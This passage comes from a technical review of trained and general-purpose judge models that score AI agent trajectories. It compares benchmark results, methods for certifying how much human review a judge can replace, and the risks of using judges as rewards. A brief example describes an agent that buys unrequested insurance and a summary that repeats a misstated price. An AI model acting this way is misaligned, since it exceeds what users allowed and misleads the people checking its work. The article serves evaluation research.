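| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 53.9 | 48.2 | 34.9 | 23.4 | 44.8 | 25.2 | 81.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 60.3 | 51.8 | 55.5 | 53.3 | 64.7 | 87.0 | 78.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, untrained | 61.4 | 57.1 | 59.6 | 64.2 | 69.8 | 80.8 | 84.1 |

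Training clearly helped. The untrained model's scores were far below 50%, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer, and Tang and colleagues did find many replies in the wrong format. But between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, the trained judge was still close to guessing. They report that their small judges beat much larger models. The judges did beat several, but the untrained 72-billion-parameter model in the table did better at every length except the longest. All three models scored higher at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000, so the longest examples may be easier.

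Labelling a short version and training on the full one could also work for agents. For the flight booking with the unwanted insurance, a labelling model could read just the user's messages, the booking call, the confirmation and the agent's last message. The judge would then learn to reach the same verdict from the whole record. But if the short version leaves out the user's second message, the label won't reflect the request for an afternoon flight.

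If a trajectory still doesn't fit, the developer has to shorten it. Cutting from the end removes the agent's final claim and often the final state. Gan and colleagues cut from the middle, which keeps the request and the result but can remove evidence that a constraint changed or that the agent made an unrequested purchase. Their judge still ranked web trajectories well, so the middle may not matter much for many short web tasks.

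A summary can cover the whole run, but a model that writes one may repeat the agent's own account. For example, it might write "The agent booked the 1 p.m. flight for $215" when the booking actually cost $255. It is safer to have a program keep every user message, tool call and error in full, and trim only long outputs and repeated page text. For records with many screenshots, the developer can select evidence for each criterion, as the Universal Verifier does, but this requires extra model calls. Whichever method the developer chooses, the judge should see trajectories shortened the same way during training and in use.

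### Matching the form to the use

For most developers with outcome labels, a yes/no classifier is a sensible first judge to train. It needs no preference pairs or teacher model, takes relatively little computing, and gives a score to which developers can apply a threshold. A reasoning judge is worth the extra computing if people will read its explanations, or if the classifier keeps missing faults that a reasoning model finds in the same record.

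| Use | Suitable form | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating a success rate | Yes/no classifier | Gives an absolute verdict, which labelled trajectories can calibrate |
| Filtering training data | Yes/no classifier with a high threshold | Passed failures do the most harm |
| Clearing failures from a review queue | Yes/no classifier with a low threshold; possibly μ above λ | Wrongly rejected successes are lost |
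| Choosing among two to four attempts | Reasoning judge that compares pairs | Few comparisons, and small differences matter |
| Choosing among many attempts | Scalar model trained on pairs | One reading per attempt, and task difficulty cancels out |
| Rewarding an agent for completing tasks | Yes/no classifier | One fast score per attempt, on a fixed scale |
| Rewarding qualities that people can only compare | Scalar model trained on pairs | Learns from preferences but scores each attempt alone |
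| Explaining faults to a developer or to the agent | Reasoning judge, trained with GRPO if affordable | The written critique is the product |

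## Trained and general-purpose judges compared

Training usually makes a model a better judge than it was before, but a developer also needs to know whether the trained judge beats the best general model they could have prompted instead. Many papers omit this comparison and report only how much a model improved or how far it beat older trained judges.

The choice of test tasks matters as much as the choice of judge to compare against. A judge trained on one benchmark may do well on new tasks from that benchmark because it has learned how that benchmark's labels are assigned. Only a test on other kinds of tasks can show that it has learned to judge agents more generally.

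### Tool-use dialogues and web tasks

Gan and colleagues ran the most direct comparison on whole trajectories. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on each of several datasets and tested it on held-out tasks from the same dataset. On two of the datasets, they also tested leading general-purpose models, which reasoned about each trajectory and then gave a probability of success. The scores are AUROC.

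| Judge | Tool-use dialogues | Web tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B, untrained | 0.798 | 0.897 |
| Qwen 4B, trained | 0.903 | 0.922 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.794 | 0.929 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.847 | 0.905 |

Training clearly helped on the tool-use dialogues. The test set has 1,280 trajectories but only 84 tasks, and attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome, so Gan and colleagues estimate that the set carries as much information as 257 independent trajectories. With that smaller effective sample, the gain of 0.105 is still about three standard errors. The 200 web trajectories are equivalent to only about 91 independent ones, so each web score has a standard error of roughly 0.04 and the differences in that column could easily be noise. The untrained small model was already about as good as GPT-5.6 Sol on the web tasks, which left almost no room for training to improve it.

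Sonnet 5's figure on tool use is less reliable than the others because the model gave a readable probability for only 741 of the 1,280 dialogues, and Gan and colleagues excluded the rest from its score. GPT-5.6 Sol gave one for 1,194, so it is the fairer comparison.

Some of the gain on tool use may come from learning how the benchmark assigns labels. The dialogues come from τ²-bench, a successor to *τ-bench*, and a dialogue counts as a success if it passes a database check. A general judge may fail an agent for breaking a rule that the check doesn't cover, while a trained judge can learn to ignore such violations. Every judge was asked whether the agent had truly completed its task, but the prompt didn't explain what the check covers. Adding that explanation might have closed part of the gap between general and trained judges without any training.

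On the other datasets, training changed little or the test was too small to tell whether it helped. AUROC went from 0.864 to 0.873 on terminal tasks. On simple web tasks, it went from 0.983 to 0.994 for strong agents and from 0.983 to 0.977 for weak ones. On the larger of two code datasets, it rose from 0.53 to 0.645 after fine-tuning, then fell back to 0.53 after reinforcement learning. Gan and colleagues trained each judge only once, so changes of one or two hundredths could easily be due to chance.

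The judges also differed in the share of trajectories they could safely reject without human review, as defined earlier. On tool use, the trained judge could reject 29.7%, while the untrained model, GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet 5 could reject none, because too many of the trajectories they scored lowest were successes. On web tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol could reject 70.4% and the trained judge 58.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol would save more review work than the trained judge on web tasks, at about 100 times the cost per trajectory, but would save none on tool use.

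### An early comparison on nine tasks

*AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) covered a wider range of tasks with much weaker models. An 8-billion-parameter Llama agent attempted each task five times, and a judge chose one attempt. One judge was an 8-billion-parameter model that was given a prompt but not trained for judging. The other was a reward model trained on three of the nine tasks: shopping on a website, household chores in a text simulation, and simulated science experiments. The remaining six tasks included text games, mazes and tool use.

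| How the attempt was chosen | Three training tasks | Six other tasks | All nine, weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt, no judge | 52.5 | 47.0 | 52.7 |
| Prompted judge | 48.0 | 49.8 | 52.1 |
| Trained judge | 60.1 | 56.7 | 61.5 |

The first two columns are simple averages of the task scores, each of which is either a success rate or the share of the task completed. The trained judge was ahead of the prompted one on eight of the nine tasks, including five it had never trained on. The prompted judge led by one point on the ninth, a set of questions that the agent answered by querying tools.

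However, the prompted judge was very weak. On the three training tasks, taking a single attempt would have worked better than using it. Xia and colleagues' results support their conclusion that a model of this size can't guide an agent without training. But they didn't test a stronger model as a judge, so the results can't show that training beats prompting in general.

### A general model that beat trained judges

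The way a developer reads a general judge's score can matter more than training. A prompted judge normally writes a single number, so two attempts of different quality often tie. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, instead look at the probability the model assigns to each of 20 possible scores and take the weighted average:

score = Σ p(level) × level

Suppose a judge gives one trajectory a 60% chance of scoring 15 and a 40% chance of scoring 12, and gives another trajectory a 90% chance of 15 and a 10% chance of 12. An ordinary judge would score both 15. Weighting the scores by their probabilities gives averages of 13.8 and 14.7, which distinguishes the two trajectories. Kwok and colleagues also average over repeated runs and several criteria.

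They tested this on 500 pairs of videos of robots following instructions, where the judge had to choose the robot that made more progress.

| Judge | Training on robot data | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 35B, one written score | None | 70.8% |
| Robometer-4B | About 1 million comparisons | 78.8% |
| RoboReward-8B | About 45,000 episodes | 81.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, weighted scores over eight runs | None | 87.4% |

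The pairs came from the benchmark released with RoboReward, so the RoboReward model had been trained for this kind of data. If Kwok and colleagues had tested only the ordinary prompt, training would have appeared to add more than 10 points. With better scoring, the general model finished 6 points ahead. But it is more than four times the size of either trained judge, so the result doesn't show that training was useless. The same scoring also improved a trained judge, reducing RoboReward-8B's average error against human ratings from 1.11 to 0.72.

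### Single tool calls

Training has also helped judges of single responses. *ToolRM* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 17.94% higher accuracy, but its abstract doesn't name the baseline. In the paper's earlier version, *One Model to Critique Them All*, the corresponding figure was a gain of 14.28 percentage points over the same model before training. The trained model's lead over the best general model was about half as large.

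| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, untrained | 57.6% |
| OpenAI o3 | 59.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.2% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward (scalar, trained on 2.4 million general preference pairs) | 71.2% |
| ToolRM, from Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 71.9% |

These figures come from 2,983 pairs of responses based on BFCL, a benchmark of tool calls. Li and colleagues kept BFCL tasks out of the training data, so the judge had not seen these tasks, but it had been trained to make the same kind of judgement. Three other Qwen models improved by 7 to 10 points with the same training, so the gain was not specific to one starting model.

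InternLM2's and ToolRM's scores are not directly comparable because, as explained earlier, a language-model judge had to be right in both orders, which is harder than the single test that a scalar model faces. ToolRM may have been right in one order on each pair it failed, so its accuracy averaged over both orders would be between 72% and 86%. It is therefore probably better than InternLM2, by an unknown amount. By the same reasoning, Claude 4 Sonnet would get between 64% and 82%, so these figures don't show whether it is better or worse than a reward model that never trained specifically on tool calls.

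ToolRM also outperformed Claude 4 Sonnet on multi-turn tasks, with 52.1% accuracy compared with 41.0%, even though it was trained only on single responses. Before training, its accuracy on these tasks was 33.5%. All the general models in this comparison date from 2025 or earlier.

### Single steps

In *ToolPRMBench*, Li and colleagues compared judges that choose between two possible next actions, so guessing scores 50%. They trained three versions of Qwen3-4B on examples from the BFCL and ToolSandbox benchmarks, then tested them on other examples from those benchmarks and on two further benchmarks, GTA and ToolTalk.

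| Judge | BFCL and ToolSandbox | GTA and ToolTalk | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 34.0% | 64.9% | 49.4% |
| Fine-tuned on verdicts | 62.7% | 51.6% | 57.1% |
| Fine-tuned on reasoning and verdicts | 70.4% | 56.0% | 63.2% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 78.2% | 79.0% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5 | 63.9% | 84.9% | 74.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 58.0% | 92.3% | 75.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.1% | 88.4% | 73.2% |

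The judge trained by reinforcement learning has the highest overall average, which Li and colleagues present as evidence for specialised training. But its lead comes entirely from BFCL, where it scored 86.4% and the three commercial models between 41% and 46%. Across the other three benchmarks it averaged 76%, about 8 points below each commercial model.

Strong models did no better than guessing on BFCL, which is odd, especially since GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku had helped to check the benchmark's labels. In that check, Li and colleagues asked each model whether the supposedly correct action was better than the other, a phrasing that may invite agreement. In the test, the judge had to choose between two actions without knowing which one was supposed to be correct.

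The way the BFCL pairs were built offers another explanation. In each pair, the worse action is the one the agent took and the better one is a correction written by a different language model, so a judge trained on them could learn to recognise the second model's style. The ToolSandbox pairs have the same weakness. Nobody has checked whether this happened, but a developer could test it by having the second model reword the agent's action and seeing whether the trained judge still prefers the correction.

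### Judges of code repairs

Older trained judges of code do worse than general models. In *Dockerless*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested four general models and five trained judges on 776 attempts to fix software bugs, balanced between successes and failures. The table gives the AUROC for some of these models, first on Python bugs from SWE-bench Verified, then on bugs in other languages from Multi-SWE-bench.

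| Judge | Trained? | SWE-bench Verified | Multi-SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands Critic | Yes | 0.486 | 0.522 |
| SWE-Gym | Yes | 0.610 | 0.537 |
| DeepSWE | Yes | 0.667 | 0.629 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | No | 0.707 | 0.639 |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 0.759 | 0.595 |
| Dockerless | Yes | 0.810 | 0.721 |

All four general-purpose models beat all four older trained judges on the Python bugs. The ranking was mixed on the other languages, where GPT-5.4 scored below DeepSWE. Dockerless, a 9-billion-parameter judge trained on 3,700 issues, did best on both.

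Dockerless differs from the general models in more than its training. Before giving a verdict, it writes two to four questions about what the fix should do and sends separate agents to search the code for answers. A general model could follow the same procedure, so part of Dockerless's lead may come from the search rather than its training. Dockerless also works from a known correct fix, which developers have for old bugs but not for new requests. If the general models received that fix too, some of their lead over the older judges may come from having it.

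The two other studies of code didn't compare their judges with a leading general model. Shum and colleagues compared SWE-RM only with older trained judges and methods that run tests. The table gives results for two of the three agents they tested, Qwen3-Coder-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Max, in that order.

| Method | AUROC | Bugs fixed with best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt, no judge | – | 51.6% / 67.0% |
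| SWE-Gym | 0.776 / 0.752 | 51.2% / 65.4% |
| DeepSWE, without running tests | 0.758 / 0.740 | 53.2% / 66.2% |
| DeepSWE, running tests | – | 54.6% / 67.6% |
| SWE-RM | 0.783 / 0.768 | 62.0% / 74.6% |

SWE-RM is much better than the older judges at choosing among attempts, although its AUROC is only slightly higher. It can read far longer trajectories, which helps explain the difference. Zeng and colleagues didn't test SWE-RM, but they found that GPT-5.4 beat both SWE-Gym and DeepSWE on bugs from SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that Shum and colleagues used. The most important comparison for SWE-RM is therefore with a good general model.

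Hu and Chong compared their judge, SWE-Critix, only with the same model before training. The untrained model was a poor baseline, because it rejected just 68 of 43,445 trajectories. After training, the judge rejected 64% of the failures and passed 85% of the successes. The test bugs were new to the judge, but the same agent had produced all the trajectories. Results also varied with the source of the bugs. On R2E-Gym, the judge was right 62% of the time, less than the 68% it would have scored by passing everything.

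### Whether code repairs can be judged from the trajectory

Gan and colleagues' results on code conflict with SWE-RM's. Their judges had an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.65, while SWE-RM reached 0.75 to 0.78, depending on the agent. Gan and colleagues attribute their judges' low scores to the domain itself, because the outcome is decided by hidden tests that never appear in the trajectory.

Hidden tests can't be the whole explanation, because they also decided the outcomes in Shum and colleagues' data. Hu and Chong's results are an even closer comparison, because some of their test bugs come from SWE-rebench, the source of Gan and colleagues' main code dataset, and the agents in both studies ran in a program called OpenHands. On the SWE-rebench bugs, SWE-Critix recognised 79% of the successes and 77% of the failures. For a judge that answers only yes or no, AUROC is the average of those two rates,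 so SWE-Critix would score 0.78. A judge can therefore often tell, without seeing the tests, whether a repair will pass them.

Input length is the most likely cause of the difference. Gan and colleagues' judge read at most 5,120 tokens, with the middle of each trajectory cut out. Most of Shum and colleagues' trajectories had between 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. If trajectories in the two studies were similar in length, Gan and colleagues' judge read about 8% to 16% of a typical one. The cut may have removed the repair itself, which would leave the judge able to do little more than guess. SWE-RM can read up to 256,000 tokens, and its prompt repeats the final code change after the trajectory.

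The amount of training data probably matters less. Judging by the size of their test set, Gan and colleagues fine-tuned their code judge on roughly 2,400 trajectories, compared with about 100,000 for SWE-RM. But SWE-Gym's judge was trained on only 2,636 and still scored 0.72 to 0.78 in Shum and colleagues' test. That judge has 32 billion parameters and Gan and colleagues' has 4 billion, so model size could explain part of the gap.

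Differences between the test sets also make AUROC scores from separate papers hard to compare. SWE-Gym's judge scored 0.72 to 0.78 on Shum and colleagues' attempts at the SWE-bench Verified bugs, but 0.61 on the attempts that Zeng and colleagues collected for the same benchmark. That gap of 0.11 to 0.17 could explain much of the conflict. Giving Gan and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model the full trajectories with the same labels, and measuring how much its score rises, could settle the matter.

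Gan and colleagues also say that leading general models fail on code, but they report those models' results only for the tool-use dialogues and the web tasks. A developer of coding agents shouldn't treat 0.53 as a limit on what either kind of judge can do.

### Judging unfamiliar kinds of task

Ordinary fine-tuning can make a judge worse on tasks unlike its training data. *ToolPRMBench* used no training examples from two benchmarks, GTA and ToolTalk. On these, the untrained model scored 64.9% and the judge fine-tuned on verdicts scored 51.6%, a relative drop of 20.4%. The judge that also learned from a teacher's reasoning did 13.6% worse than the untrained model in relative terms, while the one trained by reinforcement learning did 21.8% better, reaching 79.0%. All three commercial models still beat the reinforcement-trained judge by 6 to 13 points, so any of them would have been a better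 choice for a developer who expects new kinds of task.

Li and colleagues also tested Web-Shepherd, an 8-billion-parameter judge that Chae and colleagues trained in 2025 to assess the steps of web agents. It averaged 49.2% across the four benchmarks, compared with 53.7% for a general-purpose Qwen model of the same size. Three judges trained to check steps in mathematics scored 51% to 53%. Training on web or mathematics steps didn't carry over to judging tool calls.

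Gan and colleagues tested transfer between whole domains by leaving one domain out of the training data. Their results for web tasks look encouraging only without a comparison to the untrained model.

| Training data | AUROC on web tasks | AUROC on tool-use dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.897 | 0.798 |
| Other domains only | 0.902 | 0.794 |
| The same domain | 0.922 | 0.903 |

Training a judge on other domains added almost nothing to its performance on web trajectories. A judge trained this way scored within 0.02 of one trained on web data, but the untrained model was already within 0.025. The training also added nothing on the tool-use dialogues, where the judge's performance needed improving. The practical gain was small, with the share of web trajectories the judge could safely reject rising from 51% to 56%, or by about 10 of the 200 in the test.

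Gan and colleagues tried to adapt a judge to a new domain using its own verdicts. The judge labels trajectories as failures when it is most confident that they failed, then trains on those labels. On web tasks it labelled 262 of 914 trajectories, of which only about two were successes. This raised the share it could safely reject from 57.5% to 58.5%, a gain of two trajectories in the test set. A second round lowered the share to 46.5%, even though few of the new labels were wrong, because the judge was adding only one kind of example. The method couldn't start on the tool-use dialogues because there was no range of scores in which the transferred judge could safely label trajectories. It still needs some labelled trajectories from the new domain to set the threshold.

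*AgentRM* gives the best evidence that a trained judge can transfer. Xia and colleagues also trained judges on one task at a time and measured how much each improved the choice among five attempts.

| Trained only on | Shopping | Household chores | Science experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | +9.0 | +5.7 | +16.3 |
| Household chores | −2.1 | +7.0 | −0.1 |
| Science experiments | 0.0 | +4.8 | +14.4 |

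The shopping judge helped on all three tasks, while the one trained on household chores helped only on its own. Xia and colleagues suggest this may be because the household-chore labels recorded only success or failure, while the others recorded partial progress. A judge trained on all three tasks did better than any of the single-task judges on most of the nine tasks. Training on varied tasks therefore seems to help, but a developer can't predict which new tasks will benefit. On one planning task outside the training set, even the judge trained on all three chose attempts that scored lower than the agent did by itself (33.3 against 37.7).

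### Comparisons with newer general models

General-purpose judges have improved since most of these papers chose which ones to compare against, partly because developers now give them more ways to examine the evidence. On the computer tasks in *AgentHorizon*, GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures) was 68.6% with an ordinary prompt. It reached 80.9%, without any training, when the model worked inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The benefit depends on the model, so a developer would have to test it.

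*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) tested several recent general models as judges of individual criteria. With its method, called Sauron, GPT-5.6 Sol had an F1 of 0.96 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 0.95. GPT-5.6 Luna had 0.91, and running the test with it cost $7.80, compared with $298 for Sol. Checking one criterion is easier than judging a whole trajectory, and none of these models was specially trained as a judge. But the result weakens the argument that developers need to train a small judge to save money. A fair comparison of trained and general-purpose judges has to include cheap general models as well as the best ones.

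GPT-5.6 Sol is the newest general model compared with a trained judge in the studies described here. None of these comparisons includes GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5, although other studies have already used both as judges. A trained judge doesn't change until someone retrains it, so one that beat last year's general models may no longer beat the current ones. Developers who keep a set of labelled trajectories out of training can repeat the comparison whenever a new general model appears.

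## Using a trained judge to select, filter and reward

A judge can be good at one job and bad at another, so developers should test it on the job they want it to do. To pick the best of several attempts, a judge only has to give its highest score to a good one. When it is used to clear failures out of a review queue, very few of the trajectories it scores low should be successes. When it supplies rewards, every score matters, because the agent learns from all its attempts.

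### Picking the best of several attempts

Wang and colleagues tested whether judges that do well on Plan-RewardBench are also better at choosing among an agent's attempts. An agent built on Qwen3-32B made four attempts at each task in BFCL v4, a newer version of the tool-calling benchmark. Each judge picked one attempt per task, and the benchmark's evaluator scored the picks.

| Who chose | Accuracy on Plan-RewardBench | BFCL v4 score | Share of the possible gain |
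|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | 49.32 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-8B | 50.67% | 49.41 | 1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (scalar) | 66.46% | 52.13 | 23% |
| RRM-32B (generative) | 66.45% | 52.35 | 25% |
| Qwen-Max | 68.92% | 54.19 | 40% |
| Qwen-Plus | 69.96% | 55.14 | 48% |
| Perfect chooser | – | 61.47 | 100% |

Qwen-Plus raised the score from 49.32 to 55.14, which is 48% of the gain a perfect chooser would achieve. A perfect chooser would score only 61.47, because all four attempts failed on some tasks.

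None of these judges specialises in agent trajectories, so the test gives a baseline for a specialised judge to beat but doesn't show what one would add. The test also gives some support to Plan-RewardBench as a screening test, because the judges rank in almost the same order on both benchmarks, though five judges is a small sample.

Selection takes more compute because the developer has to run the agent four times instead of once and then run the judge. The developer also needs a way to measure the success rate of the selected attempts without relying on the judge. Suppose a judge passes 16% of failures and its errors are independent. If all four attempts at a task fail, the judge will pass at least one of them 50% of the time and select an attempt that it wrongly passed. A success rate based on the judge's own verdicts would therefore be too high.

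### Filtering training data

*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (Lù and Reddy, 2026) measures how much an agent gains when a judge filters its training data. Gemini 3 Pro attempted 3,000 web tasks, and a judge built on the same model decided which attempts had succeeded. The judge received a hint about each task's expected result, such as the confirmation message that should appear. Lù and Reddy then trained a 9-billion-parameter agent on the attempts and tested it on 381 WebArena tasks.

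| Training data | Trajectories | Success rate on WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the judge passed | 2,322 | 41.5% |
| Part of what the judge passed | 715 | 37.0% |
| Everything, with no filter | 2,999 | 37.0% |

Adding the 677 rejected trajectories cancelled the benefit of about 1,600 accepted ones. The difference of 4.5 percentage points is only 17 tasks, so chance may explain part of it. In a smaller comparison with 600 trajectories, the success rate was 37.8% with the judge's hints and 35.4% without them, a difference of 9 tasks, which is too small to show whether the hints help.

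This experiment supports filtering, but the judge was a general model. Lù and Reddy also didn't compare its verdicts with human labels, so nobody knows how many failures remained in the filtered set. To test whether a trained judge filters better, a developer could set both judges' thresholds to keep the same number of trajectories, then have people label a sample of what each kept. The sample should cover easy and hard tasks separately, because a strict judge may keep mostly easy successes, and an agent trained on those would see few examples of hard tasks.

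### How much reviewing a judge can take over

Gan and colleagues asked how many trajectories a judge can decide without human review while keeping its error rate below a limit. The developer chooses an error budget, say 10%, and a confidence level, say 95%. The judge rejects every trajectory that scores below a threshold, and people review the rest. The error rate is the share of rejected trajectories that were successful. A *certificate* gives the largest share of all trajectories that the judge can reject while its error rate stays within the budget, at the chosen confidence level.

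The usual calculation of such a bound counts every trajectory as separate evidence, even though attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. If a judge correctly rejects eight attempts at each of five tasks, those 40 rejections may only show that it can recognise five failures.

A standard formula shows how much information the repeats cost:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of attempts per task and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. One of the web datasets has 16 attempts at each of 32 tasks, with a correlation of 0.80. The design effect is 1 + 15 × 0.80 = 13, so the 512 trajectories carry about as much information as 39 independent ones.

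On that dataset, with a 20% limit on the error rate, the usual calculation allowed a judge to reject 98% of the trajectories. Gan and colleagues then drew many random samples of the tasks to see how the error rate varied. It exceeded 20% in 17.5% of the samples, although the bound allowed this in only 5%.

Their own method, TaskBoot, builds this resampling into the choice of threshold:

1. Fix 40 candidate thresholds in advance.
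2. Draw tasks at random from the labelled set, allowing repeats, until the sample has as many tasks as the original. Keep all the attempts at a task together.
3. Calculate the error rate at each threshold, and repeat with many new samples.
4. Accept a threshold only if its error rate stays within the budget in at least 99.875% of the samples.
5. Use the accepted threshold that rejects the most trajectories.

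The strict figure in step 4 comes from dividing the 5% allowance among the 40 thresholds. The division is needed because testing more thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by luck.

TaskBoot's guarantee is approximate, but in simulations with known answers it exceeded the budget in at most 1% of trials, even with only 20 tasks. Two stricter methods with exact guarantees certified nothing on any of the seven real datasets.

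The evidence against the usual calculation is weaker than it appears from the 17.5% figure. The serious failure occurred on one dataset, and the usual bound held in every simulation, including three that Gan and colleagues designed to break it. The resampling audit is also similar to the test TaskBoot uses to choose its thresholds, which gives TaskBoot an advantage. Keeping attempts at the same task together is still sensible, because it barely reduced coverage in the simulations.

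The certified share can also be high because the agent is weak. In the dataset with the 98% figure, the agents succeeded only 16% of the time. A judge that rejected everything would have an error rate of 16%, within the 20% budget, but would throw away every success. Developers should look at the share of successes lost as well as the certificate.

At a 10% budget, the trained judge would spare people from reviewing about 30% of the tool-use dialogues and 59% of the web tasks, the shares given earlier. If a review takes six minutes, that would save about 30 and 59 hours per 1,000 trajectories. When Gan and colleagues set the threshold on one group of tasks and checked it on another, only 1.2% of the rejected dialogues and 2.7% of the rejected web trajectories were successes. But the tool-use share is less stable than the web share. On the tasks set aside for calibration, the same procedure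 certified 15% of dialogues and 54% of web trajectories.

All of this work consists of rejecting failed trajectories. At a 10% budget, no judge could certify any trajectories as successes on any dataset. At 20%, one judge could certify 27% of the tool-use dialogues as successes. The certificate can therefore shorten a review queue, but it can't yet guarantee that a training set contains only successful trajectories.

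Like the AUROC, the certificate depends only on the order of the scores, so recalibrating a judge doesn't change it. A judge that can't certify anything has to rank trajectories better to be useful for this job.

### Forecasting the saving before training

Gan and colleagues also found a formula that predicts the certified share from two numbers, both of which a developer can estimate from a few hundred labelled trajectories:

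certified share = 1.08 × (1 − success rate) × (2 × AUROC − 1) − 0.05

The AUROC is that of the untrained model. The first bracket is the supply of failures to reject. The second is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. On the web tasks, the success rate was 0.26 and the AUROC 0.897:

1.08 × 0.74 × 0.794 − 0.05 = 0.585

This matches the 58.5% that the trained judge achieved, but Gan and colleagues had used the web tasks to fit the formula. The formula gives 28% on the tool-use dialogues, against 30% in practice, and 47% on terminal tasks, against 38% for the best judge. When they left out each dataset in turn and predicted its result from the other six, the average error was 3.9 percentage points. That is impressive for such a simple formula, although seven datasets are few.

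The forecast gives the total share, not the part that training adds. The untrained model could already reject 51% on the web tasks but none on tool use. A developer should also run the certificate on the untrained judge before deciding whether to train.

The formula also implies that the saving in human review shrinks as the agent improves, even if the judge gets no worse. If the success rate on the web tasks rose from 26% to 50% and the AUROC stayed the same, the forecast saving would drop from 59% to 38%.

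### Why a good selector can be a bad reward

Shum and colleagues showed most clearly that a judge needs different qualities for selection and for reward. They used each of the two judges described earlier, which were almost equally good at best-of-N selection, as the source of rewards in reinforcement learning. The coding agent improved smoothly with one judge, but training became unstable and eventually collapsed with the other, which had a lower AUROC and worse calibration.

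Reinforcement learning uses every attempt's score to update the policy, while best-of-N selection uses only the top score. If the judge's AUROC is 0.75, it scores the failure higher in a quarter of all pairs of one success and one failure, and each of those pairs trains the agent to favour the wrong attempt. Calibration affects the size of the updates. If trajectories with a score of 0.9 succeed only 60% of the time, the agent gets too much reward for repeating them.

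Shum and colleagues derive their argument about calibration for a simple form of training that uses the raw score as the reward. Their experiments, however, subtract the average score for the task and divide by the standard deviation, as GRPO does. Halving every score would ruin the calibration but leave these normalised rewards unchanged. The harmful errors are those that differ between attempts at the same task, such as overconfidence about long trajectories. A developer who uses a judge as the only reward should therefore check its ranking within each task before its overall calibration.

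The experiment also can't show which weakness caused the collapse. The two judges differed in AUROC, calibration and training data all at once.

### Combining the judge with tests

Calibration matters more when a developer adds the judge's score to another reward, because the two need compatible scales. Shum and colleagues combined SWE-RM's score, s, which lies between 0 and 1, with the result of the project's tests:

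- reward = 1 + s if the tests pass
- reward = −0.5 + s if the agent doesn't finish
- reward = s otherwise

A fix that passes the tests earns between 1 and 2, and a finished fix that fails them earns between 0 and 1. The judge can therefore rank one passing fix above another but can't rank a failing fix above a passing one. It can also rank an unfinished run above a finished failure. For example, an unfinished run with a score of 0.9 earns 0.4, which is more than a finished failure with a score of 0.3 earns.

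The judge is most useful, and riskiest, when every attempt at a task fails. Tests alone would give every attempt the same reward, so the agent would learn nothing, but the judge's score lets it learn from the most promising failure. The risk is that dividing by the standard deviation magnifies trivial differences. If four failed attempts score 0.12, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.08, their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, the same as if the gaps between the scores were ten times larger. Shum and colleagues reduce this risk by dropping problems that are too hard or too easy for the agent.

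The table gives the share of tasks that the trained agents solved, in percent, with one attempt at each.

| Reward during training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 54.8 | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| Tests alone | 51.8 | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| SWE-RM alone | – | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
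| Poorly calibrated judge alone | – | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

Adding the judge to the tests raised the score on SWE-bench Verified by 3 percentage points, or 15 bugs, which could be chance. The combination also scored highest on the other four benchmarks, which makes chance less likely. But all five results come from the same trained agents, so one lucky training run would raise all of the combination's scores.

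SWE-RM alone did about as well as tests alone on the four additional benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, it led to faster progress early in training but weaker results later. This is encouraging for developers whose tasks have no tests, although SWE-RM was trained on about 100,000 trajectories labelled by tests.

Agents trained with the poorly calibrated judge solved roughly half as many tasks. That judge had been trained on 5,000 trajectories from a single source and also had a lower AUROC, so calibration is only part of the explanation. A weak judge might give a small gain or none when used for selection, but it can waste the whole training run when used as the reward.

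### Five checks on a reward model

*AgentOmnia* (2026), by Huawei Cloud's post-training team, sets out five checks for choosing a reward model before training an agent with GRPO or a similar method. The checks require several correctly labelled attempts at each task. Each check gives a score of up to 1.

Suppose an agent makes four attempts at a task and two succeed. The judge gives the successes 0.9 and 0.5 and the failures 0.6 and 0.2. Its AUROC on this task is 0.75, since it scores the success higher in three of the four success-failure pairs. The scores have a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so the advantages are 1.4 and −0.2 for the successes and 0.2 and −1.4 for the failures. With correct rewards, they would be 1, 1, −1 and −1.

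| Check | Question | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric accuracy | Does the judge apply both simple and difficult criteria correctly? | – |
| Ranking | Does it put attempts at one task in the right order? | 0.70 |
| Direction | Does it encourage good attempts and discourage bad ones? | 0.50 |
| Size | Are the advantages about as large as they should be? | 0.20 |
| Repeatability | Does it give the same score when it runs again? | 0.96 |

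For rubric accuracy, *AgentOmnia* scores simple criteria, such as the format of an answer, separately from difficult ones, such as a complex procedure. It then takes a weighted harmonic mean of the two scores, which stays low if either score is low. A plain average could hide poor results on the difficult criteria, because simple ones are more common.

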